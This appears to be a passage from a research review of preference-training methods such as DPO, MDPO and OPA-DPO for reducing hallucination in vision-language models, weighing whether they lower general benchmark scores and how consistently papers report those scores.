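In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3B model, and LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 preference pairs, once with plain DPO and once with their own method, which also contrasts images. They kept all other settings the same. They tested the models only on MMHal-Bench, Object HalBench and AMBER, which all measure hallucination, so the results don't show whether either method had an alignment tax, though the experiment would have suited a study of one. They acknowledge among the limitations that three benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks.

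Wang and colleagues' results on AMBER suggest that the training can also change coverage, the share of an image's objects that a model mentions. Bunny's coverage fell from 75.6% to 74.1% with plain DPO and to 67.4% with MDPO. They considered this minor next to the reduction in hallucination. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage rose slightly with MDPO, from 51.8% to 52.4%.

Bunny's overall score on MMHal-Bench rose from 2.11 to 2.96 out of 6 after MDPO. Nearly half of the gain came from questions with a false premise, where Bunny's score rose from 0.83 to 4.17. On questions about the attributes of objects, such as their color or shape, the score fell from 3.92 to 3.08. General benchmarks also ask about attributes, but this category has only 12 questions, which is too few to replace a general benchmark.

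Some papers that include general benchmarks also omit those scores for some models. The RLAIF-V team used the pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train four other models (the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2). They reported how much the hallucination rates fell but gave no MMStar scores. The pairs were off-policy for these models because another model had written the answers. The MMStar gains in the paper's main results all come from on-policy training, so they do not show whether off-policy training is equally harmless. The RLHF-V team likewise trained LLaVA on its human corrections and reported only the effect on hallucination.

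### Whether the reporting is consistent

The table lists the changes in general benchmark scores that the authors reported for their main method. A dash means they gave no score.

| Method | MME (total) | MMBench | MMStar | LLaVA-Bench | Other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF (2023) | – | −0.7 (7B), +2.6 (13B) | – | +7.8 (7B), +10.4 (13B) | – |
| HA-DPO (2023) | +394 (MiniGPT-4), +72 (InstructBLIP), −50 (LLaVA-1.5) | – | – | – | – |
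| RLHF-V (2023) | – | – | – | +3.8, −4.4, −6.1 (by category) | VQAv2: 80.0, no score for Muffin |
| RLAIF-V (2024) | – | – | +2.1 (7B), +1.2 (12B) | – | – |
| MDPO (2024) | – | – | – | – | – |
| PEA-DPO (2026) | – | – | +2.5 | +4.2 | AI2D +2.8; MMMU −1.3 and −1.9 |

The six papers do not report a consistent set of benchmarks. No benchmark appears in more than three of them, and MME and MMBench appear in one each. LLaVA-Bench is the most common but also the noisiest, and Feng and colleagues used a newer judge for it than the 2023 papers did. MMStar did not exist in 2023, so the first three papers could not have reported it, but MME and MMBench were available to all six groups.

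Sun and colleagues discussed a 0.7-point loss on MMBench as a possible alignment tax. Feng and colleagues described performance as comparable despite a 1.9-point loss on MMMU, for which the evidence is stronger. Zhao and colleagues did not comment on LLaVA-1.5's 50-point loss on MME. None of the six papers mentions a loss in its abstract.

Research groups may have omitted scores for reasons other than hiding losses. Evaluation takes time, reporting takes space, and a paper about hallucination has good reason to focus on hallucination tests. Several groups also published results that did not favor their methods, including Zhao and colleagues' MME results for LLaVA-1.5 and Feng and colleagues' MMMU results.

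Researchers who found a large loss on a benchmark would have a reason to omit it, and readers couldn't distinguish their paper from one by a group that never ran the test. The published changes may therefore be somewhat more favorable than the full set would be. The original MDPO paper gives no basis for estimating how much the training raised or lowered general benchmark scores. That would require running the missing benchmarks on the model before and after training.

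## What later comparisons by other researchers found

Researchers who propose newer methods usually run older ones as baselines, and they have since supplied some of the general scores missing from the MDPO paper. The most recent of these comparisons is in *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), which applied MDPO and several other methods to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a far newer model than LLaVA-1.5.

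MDPO lowered both models' scores on the general benchmarks MME and MMStar. Total MME fell from 2,321 to 2,301 in the 4B model and from 2,386 to 2,346 in the 8B model. MMStar fell from 55.4% to 54.3% in the 4B model and from 60.3% to 56.8% in the 8B model. The MME losses and the 4B model's 1.1-point MMStar loss could easily be chance. The 8B model's 3.5-point MMStar loss, about 52 of 1,500 questions, is almost two standard errors, judging from the totals alone.

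OPA-DPO, a DPO variant designed around on-policy data, raised MMStar scores instead, to 57.4% in the 4B model and 63.5% in the 8B model. MME scores rose by 17 points in one model and fell by 4 in the other. The 8B model trained with OPA-DPO scored 6.7 points higher than the other method's 8B model on the same MMStar questions, a gap of nearly four standard errors. Both methods are forms of DPO meant to reduce hallucination, so that goal alone does not determine how general scores change.

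SymMPO, which regulates the margin between chosen and rejected answers, had mixed results. It raised MME by 18 points in the first model but lowered it by 27 in the second, and it changed MMStar by less than a point in each. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that needs no preference pairs, also had mixed results. The model writes several answers to each prompt (eight in this case), and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO raised MME by 19 points in the first model and 6 in the second, while MMStar fell by 0.4 in the first and rose by 0.8 in the second.

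Reducing hallucinations does not by itself explain a loss on MMStar. In the 4B model, OPA-DPO improved the MMStar score and MDPO did not, although OPA-DPO reduced hallucinations more. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 60.8% to 38.5% with OPA-DPO and to 44.1% with MDPO. Coverage, the share of an image's objects that the descriptions mention, also fell further with OPA-DPO, from 74.2% to 66.6%, compared with 68.8% for MDPO.

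Combining GRPO with self-distillation caused the largest MME loss in the comparison, 93 points in the 4B model. In self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions it made when given extra information about the image. The combination also increased hallucination, raising the proportion of hallucinated objects on AMBER from 8.0% to 9.6%.

### How the researchers trained the baselines

Comparisons like this one remove two problems with authors' own reports, because every method starts from the same model and one group scores them all the same way. But that group has a new method to promote, and it chooses the baselines, their settings and the benchmarks. Settings that suit a method's original model may work badly on another, and the group has little reason to spend time tuning a competing method.

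Li and colleagues write that they trained MDPO, OPA-DPO and SymMPO "following their original settings", but they do not list the number of pairs or the value of β. The MDPO team chose its settings for Bunny and LLaVA-1.5, so MDPO's score losses on Qwen3-VL could come from the method or from settings that don't suit that model. Li and colleagues trained GRPO with the reward they had designed for SARGO, which penalizes lost coverage and very short answers as well as hallucination, so it is closer to a simplified SARGO than to an independent competitor. SARGO was the only method that improved both scores in both models, by 12 to 24 points on MME and about 1.4 points on MMStar.

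In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided the tuning problem by downloading four models that the original authors had trained. Three of the models, POVID, CSR and SIMA, start from LLaVA-1.5-7B. POVID uses noisy images and rejected answers into which GPT-4V inserted errors. CSR and SIMA have the model write and judge its own answers. The fourth, STIC, starts from a 7B version of LLaVA-1.6 and gets its rejected answers by giving the model corrupted images or misleading prompts. Xing and colleagues also trained both base models with plain DPO on their own preference pairs.

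Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, a different group from the MDPO team, compared sets of preference pairs. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on each set for one epoch with the same plain DPO recipe. This makes the data easier to compare, but it strips the methods of their other parts. RLHF-V lost the extra weight on corrected words, and RLAIF-V lost its repeated rounds of fresh answers. Besides these two, the sets were:

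- Topic-Overwrite, which corrects answers one topic at a time to reduce hallucination.
- VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V rated answers from 12 models for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics.
- MMPR, three million pairs intended mainly to improve step-by-step reasoning.

The same group's work also shows that a new method can easily get better treatment than its rivals. The group's own 89,000 pairs, IPA, improved Qwen2-VL but made LLaVA-1.5-7B worse. Wang and colleagues then removed the pairs with answers longer than 150 words and reported the score from the reduced set. They describe no similar change to the other data.

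In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared their method, OPPO, with plain DPO, MDPO and CHiP, which applies preferences to whole answers, segments and single tokens. They describe a training set of 8,000 samples from RLAIF-V and TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They kept the baselines' default settings but do not say whether the baselines used the same samples. They trained three base models and do not say which one produced their general benchmark scores.

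### The changes side by side

The table shows how each method's scores differ from the untrained model's. MME figures are totals, except those from Wang and colleagues, which cover perception only. A dash means there is no score.

| Tested by | Method or data | Base model | MME | MMBench | MMStar | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | MDPO | Qwen3-VL 4B | −20 | – | −1.1 | – | – | – |
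| Li and colleagues | MDPO | Qwen3-VL 8B | −40 | – | −3.5 | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | OPA-DPO | Qwen3-VL 4B | +17 | – | +2.0 | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | OPA-DPO | Qwen3-VL 8B | −4 | – | +3.2 | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | SymMPO | Qwen3-VL 4B | +18 | – | −0.4 | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | SymMPO | Qwen3-VL 8B | −27 | – | +0.7 | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3-VL 4B | +19 | – | −0.4 | – | – | – |
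| Li and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3-VL 8B | +6 | – | +0.8 | – | – | – |
| Xing and colleagues | POVID | LLaVA-1.5 7B | −16 | −0.3 | – | +0.2 | +3.2 | – |
| Xing and colleagues | CSR | LLaVA-1.5 7B | +23 | −0.5 | – | 0.0 | +4.2 | – |
| Xing and colleagues | SIMA | LLaVA-1.5 7B | +14 | 0.0 | – | +0.4 | +2.8 | – |
| Xing and colleagues | STIC | LLaVA-1.6 7B | −5 | −0.2 | – | −0.3 | +0.8 | – |
| Xing and colleagues | Plain DPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | −4 | −0.1 | – | −0.7 | – | – |
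| Xing and colleagues | Plain DPO | LLaVA-1.6 7B | +5 | −0.1 | – | −0.8 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF-V | LLaVA-1.5 7B | – | – | +0.2 | +0.4 | – | +0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF-V | Qwen2-VL 7B | +6 | – | +0.3 | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5 7B | – | – | +0.5 | −0.5 | – | +0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | RLAIF-V | Qwen2-VL 7B | −2 | – | +0.4 | −4.9 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
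| Wang and colleagues | Topic-Overwrite | LLaVA-1.5 7B | – | – | +0.4 | +2.1 | – | +0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Topic-Overwrite | Qwen2-VL 7B | +6 | – | +0.2 | −3.1 | +2.3 | −0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | VLFeedback | LLaVA-1.5 7B | – | – | +1.1 | +3.6 | – | +0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | VLFeedback | Qwen2-VL 7B | +6 | – | 0.0 | −2.5 | +4.8 | −0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | MMPR | Qwen2-VL 7B | +4 | – | −2.2 | −1.4 | +6.9 | +0.5 |
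| Zou and colleagues | Plain DPO | not named | – | −0.9 | – | – | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Zou and colleagues | MDPO | not named | – | −0.3 | – | – | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Zou and colleagues | CHiP | not named | – | +0.2 | – | – | +1.1 | −0.8 |

Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. MDPO comes closest to a consistent loss, having lowered all six scores on short-answer tests across three base models. Only the 3.5-point fall on MMStar is large enough to be meaningful on its own. Plain DPO lowered MMBench by at most 0.9 points, but Qiu and colleagues found that it clearly harmed general abilities, so the label "DPO" is a poor guide to the size of a loss.

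Results differed between the two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. LLaVA-Bench scores did not fall in any of the 12 rows that include them. Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell with all five data sets, by 1.4 to 4.9 points.

The five drops on MM-Vet are weaker evidence than they appear, because all five are measured from the same baseline score, 63.1. If the untrained model was lucky on MM-Vet's 218 questions, every trained model would appear to have lost ability. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because all five models also score below the 62.0 that Wang and colleagues quote from the model's original paper. They attribute such trade-offs to data that focus narrowly on hallucination. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because MM-Vet scores also fell with VLFeedback and MMPR, which have broader aims. MMPR also caused the only sizable MMStar loss on Qwen2-VL.

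### Losses outside the usual benchmarks

The largest losses appeared on tests that few of these papers include. One is VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. Xing and colleagues found that CSR lowered LLaVA-1.5's VizWiz score from 50.0% to 47.0% and that STIC lowered LLaVA-1.6's from 59.9% to 54.2%. VizWiz has thousands of test questions, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance. On MMBench, the same two models lost only 0.5 and 0.2 points. Each method's developers had trained the model themselves, so poor tuning by a competitor cannot explain the losses.

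Zou and colleagues found a much bigger drop on KIE-HVQA, which asks about details in blurred or partly covered documents such as identity cards and invoices. Before training, the model answered 43.5% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 29.0% with plain DPO, 27.8% with MDPO, 28.4% with CHiP and 31.6% with their own method, OPPO. The benchmark is meant to detect hallucinated text, but the lower scores also mean that the models became worse at reading documents, which is a general ability.

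Scores on KIE-HVQA fell by 12 to 16 points with all four methods, which suggests a common cause. Zou and colleagues propose that training a 7B model against hallucination slightly weakens its ability to follow long, detailed instructions like the benchmark's. In support of this, accuracy on TextHalu-Bench, another test of reading text in images, rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points. They did not test the explanation directly by repeating KIE-HVQA with shorter instructions. MMBench and MMMU scores in the same paper changed by less than a point, so they did not reveal the problem.

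### Whether newer base models lose less

Wang and colleagues ran the only direct test. They trained an older model, LLaVA-1.5, and a newer one, Qwen2-VL, with the same recipe on each of four shared data sets. They report scores on MMMU, MMStar and MM-Vet, which gives 12 changes per model. Scores fell in one of the 12 cases for LLaVA-1.5 and in seven for Qwen2-VL. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 gained 1.4 points on average, while Qwen2-VL lost 3.3.

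The newer model therefore lost more. One plausible reason is that weaker models wrote many of the answers in these data sets. An answer that improves on what LLaVA-1.5 would write may be no better than Qwen2-VL's own, and training on it could make Qwen2-VL's answers worse. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their results are also a weak guide to how much effective hallucination training would harm general scores. This training did little to reduce hallucination, so a nearly unchanged general score is less reassuring. RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and Topic-Overwrite raised Qwen2-VL's score on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and language-driven errors, by at most 0.3 points, and the model scored slightly worse than before on MMHal-Bench. Zou and colleagues found a similarly small effect on Qwen2.5-VL, where MDPO reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from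 21.1% to 20.8%. The same method reduced it from 40.4% to 24.5% on LLaVA-1.5.

MDPO substantially reduced hallucination on Qwen3-VL, but the larger model's scores on both MME and MMStar fell more than the smaller model's. This goes against Sun and colleagues' 2023 prediction that larger models would not show an alignment tax. However, the larger model is still small, at 8 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single training run.

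### Where later results differ from the authors' own

The RLAIF-V team reported that their method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMStar score by 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues later found a gain of 0.5 points, but they left out the method's repeated rounds, so their smaller gain does not contradict the original result.

The team's broader conclusion that the method does not reduce performance on other tasks is less well supported. Qwen2-VL lost 4.9 points on MM-Vet after training on the RLAIF-V data, the largest MM-Vet loss in the table, though chance cannot be ruled out from the total scores alone. LLaVA-1.5, the model the team used, lost a negligible 0.5 points.

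RLHF-V reported an average fall of 2.2 points on LLaVA-Bench, and on Qwen2-VL the score did not change. LLaVA-Bench is noisy enough that the two results are compatible. None of these comparisons includes HA-DPO, LLaVA-RLHF or PEA-DPO. For example, the only evidence for the 50-point MME loss on LLaVA-1.5 is still one run by Zhao and colleagues, who developed the method they tested.

### Nine variants on medical models

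None of the comparisons so far includes a model trained on the good answers alone, so it is hard to tell whether a change comes from the preference pairs or just from additional training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*. They drew 10,000 instructions from the original training data of each of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, and used them both for ordinary fine-tuning and to build pairs for nine DPO variants.

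They measured accuracy on three sets of questions about medical images, and the completeness of chest X-ray reports. Completeness is the percentage of statements in a reference report that the model's report supports. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Training | LLaVA-Med: questions | LLaVA-Med: reports | HuatuoGPT-Vision: questions | HuatuoGPT-Vision: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
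| Fine-tuning on good answers only | +2.3 | −4.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o inserts errors into the good answer | +2.6 | −4.8 | +4.1 | +0.5 |
| Same, with an added fine-tuning term | +3.3 | −2.7 | +2.6 | +0.6 |
| Model writes the rejected answer from a noisy image | +0.3 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Same, with an added fine-tuning term | +1.9 | −2.7 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Model writes both answers (IRPO) | +0.3 | +2.5 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
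| Clear image against noisy image | +1.3 | −3.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Same, with noise only on the important region | +2.3 | −4.5 | +3.3 | +0.4 |
| MDPO | +3.2 | −3.1 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| MMedPO, a method designed for medicine | +1.4 | −5.0 | +2.7 | +0.3 |

Every variant improved accuracy on the questions, but only seven of the 18 DPO models improved it more than fine-tuning did. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit may come from the additional training.

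The losses should be interpreted with the same caution. Seven of the nine variants made LLaVA-Med's reports less complete, by 2.7 to 5.0 points from a starting level of only 15.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered completeness by 4.9 points, so this loss can occur without training on rejected answers. Without that control, researchers studying LLaVA-Med could have mistaken the whole loss for an alignment tax. The completeness of HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports barely changed under any of the methods.

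Two experts also reviewed 40 image captions and 40 reports from LLaVA-Med and three of its trained versions. Before training, they found 9 cases where a report was too vague about anatomy, naming "the right lung" where the reference named one lobe. They found 24 such cases after fine-tuning, 22 after DPO with GPT-4o's errors and 14 after MMedPO. Vaguer wording would lower completeness even if the model recognized as much in the X-rays as before.

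Training on preference pairs reduced serious misreadings of the image, but fine-tuning did not. The experts judged that 82.5% of the original model's captions contained such misreadings, compared with 50% after DPO with GPT-4o's errors, 67.5% after MMedPO, and 85% after fine-tuning. With only 40 captions per model, the smaller differences are uncertain.

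## Experiments that vary the preference data

To isolate the effect of the preference pairs, researchers need to train the same model with the same loss on different data. Amirloo and colleagues did this in 2024 with LLaVA-1.6-7B. They first compared whole datasets, then changed the prompts, the chosen answers and the rejected answers one or two at a time.

### Three datasets, one model

They ran plain DPO on three public datasets:

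- RLHF-V has 5,700 pairs, in which the chosen answer is a human-corrected version of the rejected one.
- POVID has 17,000 pairs, in which the rejected answer is a corrupted version of the chosen one. The chosen answers come from LLaVA's own instruction-tuning data.
- VLFeedback has 80,000 sets of answers that GPT-4V ranked. The prompts come from nine sources, and a pair often combines answers from two of the 12 models.

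They trained on each full dataset and again on a random 5,000 pairs from each.

| Training data | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | GQA | TextVQA | POPE | MMHal-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 43.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 86.4 | 2.75 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V, full | 70.6 | 37.2 | 62.9 | 64.8 | 83.9 | 3.26 | 64.3 |
| POVID, full | 78.1 | 40.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 88.1 | 3.07 | 73.5 |
| VLFeedback, full | 90.6 | 43.9 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 81.8 | 2.99 | 66.7 |
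| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 64.7 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 71.8 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 68.0 |

The MMHal-Bench scores come from the judge that can see the image.

The design does not fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of how the model was trained. Amirloo and colleagues searched over learning rates, three to seven passes through the data, and values of β from 0.05 to 0.5, then reported the best result for each method. Two rows of the table may therefore differ in these settings as well as in the preference pairs. They don't say which benchmark they used to choose the best result, and they report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

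Training on RLHF-V caused the largest losses. LLaVA-Bench fell by 10.3 points, more than the roughly seven that chance could explain, and by 8.8 in the run on 5,000 pairs. MM-Vet fell by 6.8 points, a drop that would be convincing only if the models were compared answer by answer. Coverage also fell, so the model was probably describing less of each image, and LLaVA-Bench penalizes incomplete answers. Amirloo and colleagues do not report answer lengths, which would show whether the model was saying less.

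Of the three full datasets, RLHF-V also produced the best MMHal-Bench score, but reducing hallucinations does not seem to require a loss of general ability. Training on the full VLFeedback dataset improved MMHal-Bench and raised LLaVA-Bench by 9.7 points, to above the scores of the 13B and 34B models from the same family without preference training (86.1 and 88.4).

The same VLFeedback model lost 1.7 points on GQA, 1.9 on TextVQA and 4.6 on POPE, all of which call for short answers.

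The score drop after training on RLHF-V data may not occur in other models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on RLHF-V pairs, and its LLaVA-Bench score did not change. They made only one pass through the data, so the difference could be due to lighter training or to the newer model.

### The number of pairs

With 5,000 pairs instead of 80,000, VLFeedback no longer noticeably lowered scores on GQA, TextVQA or POPE, and its gain on LLaVA-Bench shrank from 9.7 points to 2.3. POVID's loss on MM-Vet shrank from 3.3 points to about half a point. Amirloo and colleagues explain that a small dataset leaves the model closer to its starting point. At the same batch size and number of passes, 80,000 pairs mean 16 times as many updates as 5,000, so a larger dataset also means longer training.

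With datasets of equal size, training on RLHF-V still lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 8.8 points, while training on POVID and VLFeedback raised it by 1.0 and 2.3 points. This is the study's best evidence that the content of the preference pairs matters, not just their number.

The two RLHF-V runs also give a rough idea of the noise in MM-Vet scores. The run on the smaller set scored 2.6 points higher, even though that set omits only about one pair in eight. A difference of two or three points between single runs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the data.

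### Ranked and corrupted rejected answers

In a ranked pair from VLFeedback, the two answers can differ in length, tone and helpfulness as well as in accuracy. Amirloo and colleagues wanted pairs that differed only in accuracy. They kept 5,000 VLFeedback prompts with their chosen answers and had GPT-4 write new rejected answers by corrupting the chosen ones. GPT-4 changed objects, counts, colors or positions so that a reader without the image could not spot the error. In one example they gave GPT-4, the corrupted answer changes a quilting book's title and authors.

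They then built three more sets with corrupted rejected answers. All three used only prompts that LLaVA had already seen in instruction tuning, and two also restricted the chosen answers to a single source.

| Rejected answers | Prompts | Chosen answers | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | GQA | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 43.9 | 80.9 | 64.2 | 2.75 |
| Ranked | varied | 12 models | 43.2 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 3.00 |
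| Corrupted | varied | 12 models | 38.0 | 86.7 | 63.9 | 3.33 |
| Corrupted | familiar | 12 models | 41.5 | 86.6 | 64.3 | 2.96 |
| Corrupted | familiar | GPT-4V | 40.1 | 86.8 | 64.0 | 3.02 |
| Corrupted | familiar | LLaVA-1.5 | 42.2 | 88.6 | 64.2 | 3.01 |

Replacing only the rejected answers improved the MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench scores but lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.2 to 38.0, equivalent to losing about 11 fully correct answers out of 218. All four models trained on corrupted answers scored below the one trained on ranked answers, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

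Corruption alone can't be the cause, however. POVID's rejected answers also contain errors that GPT-4V inserted, yet training on the 5,000-pair version kept the MM-Vet score at 43.4. Its prompts and chosen answers come from LLaVA's own training data. The MM-Vet score rises as the data becomes more familiar, from 38.0 with varied prompts to 41.5 with familiar prompts and 43.4 when the chosen answers are familiar too. Pairs that resemble earlier training data may change the model less because they contain less new material. But each increase is only about as large as the variation between runs, and Amirloo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

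Training on chosen answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is weaker than the model being trained, gave slightly higher general scores than training on chosen answers from GPT-4V. The gains on LLaVA-Bench are therefore unlikely to come simply from imitating GPT-4V. However, GPT-4V had ranked each of the LLaVA-1.5 answers best among several.

In side experiments, Amirloo and colleagues made the rejected answers less realistic, either by using a weaker language model to insert errors or by adding obvious labels such as "This response is factually incorrect." The trained models did worse, probably because they could tell the preferred and rejected answers apart without using the image.

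Even realistic pairs can contain such a shortcut. The same team trained reward models, which score answers, on each dataset and tested them on held-out pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reward model built on LLaVA-1.5 and trained on POVID scored the preferred answer higher in 99% of POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. One trained on RLHF-V did so in 86% of RLHF-V pairs and 12% of POVID pairs.

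Scores far below 50% suggest that the reward models had learned to recognize edited answers. The better answer is always the unedited one in POVID and the edited one in RLHF-V. A model that compared answers with the image should do better than chance on both. DPO has no separate reward model, but it trains on the same pairs and could learn the same cue.

The prompts also seem to matter. Amirloo and colleagues ran two forms of reinforcement learning on POVID's prompts and images, but not its answers, with feedback from a reward model trained on VLFeedback. The MM-Vet score fell to 40.5 and 42.3, and scores on other benchmarks followed much the same pattern as after DPO on POVID.

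### Rejected answers from a model with a hidden image

Amirloo and colleagues also had the model write its own rejected answers, using a method they call Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS). A vision-language model can hallucinate because it relies on what is usually true instead of what the image shows. BDHS induces such hallucinations by hiding most of the image.

BDHS starts from a correct answer and splits it into sentences. It cuts each sentence at a random point and has the model complete it with about 99% of the image's numerical features masked. For each new sentence, the model sees the original versions of the earlier ones, so errors don't accumulate. When a sentence starts with yes or no, BDHS swaps the word for its opposite half of the time. A separate language model then checks whether the result still means nearly the same as the original. If it does, BDHS tries again,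 and on the fifth attempt the model writes the whole answer without guidance.

For a photograph of Big Ben, the masked model described a tall, narrow tower that appeared to be a church steeple. An alternative, used in POVID, is to add noise to the picture. With heavy noise, the model described a "pixelated texture", which is true of the noisy picture and so a poor example of a hallucination.

With 5,000 POVID prompts and BDHS's rejected answers, MM-Vet stayed at 43.4, GQA at 64.0 and TextVQA at 65.1, while LLaVA-Bench rose to 86.3 and coverage to 75.6%. On the hallucination tests, POPE rose to 88.8%, but MMHal-Bench slipped from 2.75 to 2.71, so the model did not hallucinate any less on that test. When BDHS generated new rejected answers during training, MMHal-Bench rose to 2.99 and MM-Vet was 43.1.

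The comparison between masking and noise comes closest to a repeated experiment. Amirloo and colleagues tried three strengths of masking, which gave MM-Vet scores between 43.0 and 43.4, and five levels of noise, which gave scores between 38.8 and 41.4. Changing how the rejected answers were produced, with everything else nearly the same, shifted the score by about three points. Luck in a single training run could not explain this difference, though all eight models answered the same 218 questions, so it could still be due to a quirk of MM-Vet.

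### Answers written during training

In Online-DPO, the model itself writes both answers to each prompt during training, a judge picks the better one, and DPO uses the two as a preference pair. Amirloo and colleagues used the 34B version of LLaVA-1.6 as the judge. They also tried Mixed-DPO, which draws each pair at random from either the stored dataset or the new answers.

| Prompts | Pairs | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | GQA | MMHal-Bench |
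|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | stored | 70.6 | 37.2 | 62.9 | 3.26 |
| RLHF-V | new | 79.7 | 41.0 | 64.1 | 3.27 |
| RLHF-V | mixed | 78.5 | 41.1 | 64.1 | 3.16 |
| POVID | stored | 78.6 | 40.6 | 64.1 | 3.07 |
| POVID | new | 82.6 | 43.3 | 64.3 | 2.94 |
| POVID | mixed | 82.8 | 42.8 | 64.5 | 3.10 |

On RLHF-V prompts, the model trained on its own answers had the same MMHal-Bench score as the one trained on stored pairs, but scored 9.1 points higher on LLaVA-Bench and 3.8 points higher on MM-Vet. Using the model's own answers therefore avoided most of the damage from the RLHF-V data, though the MM-Vet score was still 2.9 points lower than before preference training.

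Online training changes two things at once, because the model learns from its own answers and a 34B model's judgments replace the human corrections. These on-policy answers did not protect the general score without a good judge. When LLaVA-1.6-7B judged its own answers to POVID prompts, its MM-Vet score fell to 40.7, as low as with the stored pairs, and its MMHal-Bench score did not improve.

The loss function can affect benchmark scores as much as the data does, so a dataset that lowers scores with DPO may not lower them with another loss. With the full POVID dataset, DPO lowered MM-Vet to 40.6, but IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, left it at 44.0.

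Except for the contrast between masking and noise, these findings about corrupted answers, familiar prompts and online training each come from one or two reported runs of a single 7B model from January 2024.

### The argument for on-policy data

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can hardly learn from answers the model would never have written itself. They start from the objective behind DPO, which penalizes the KL divergence from the reference model:

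$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the reference model gives an answer a probability close to zero, the fraction becomes enormous once the trained model gives that answer an appreciable probability. The penalty then outweighs any reward, so the ideal model never gives that answer.

DPO doesn't compute this sum, so Yang and colleagues also examine the gradient of its loss:

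$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_l) - \beta\Delta(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The factor σ(…) is the pair's weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens, β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.3 while the rejected answer stays the same. Δ(y_w) is then 30, and the weight drops to about 0.05, so the pair nearly stops contributing to training. Yet each token has become only 1.35 times as likely. A word that had a 2% chance now has a 2.7% chance, so the model will still almost never write it.

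The argument is less clear-cut in practice because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. Any particular long answer is also very improbable, even one the model has just generated. Yang and colleagues define an answer as on-policy if its probability exceeds a small threshold, but no single threshold would work for both short and long answers. The average probability per token is a better measure.

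The researchers measured the average KL divergence per token between models on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Plain DPO moved LLaVA-1.5-7B only 0.039 from its starting point on these answers, and the probabilities the model assigned to them barely changed.

Their method, OPA-DPO, makes the corrected answers likely before preference training begins:

1. The model answers a set of prompts.
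2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the errors with as few changes as possible.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers, so that it becomes likely to write them.
4. They run DPO with the fine-tuned model as the new reference, using the model's original answers as the rejected ones. The loss also compares the true image with a partly masked copy, and discourages the chosen answers from losing probability.

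With 4,800 prompts, the share of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 11.6%. Without the fine-tuning in step 3, it fell only to 22.6%, and coverage was almost identical. This comparison suggests that on-policy data helps reduce hallucination, but it does not show whether such data protects general ability, because Yang and colleagues did not run a general benchmark on the version without fine-tuning.

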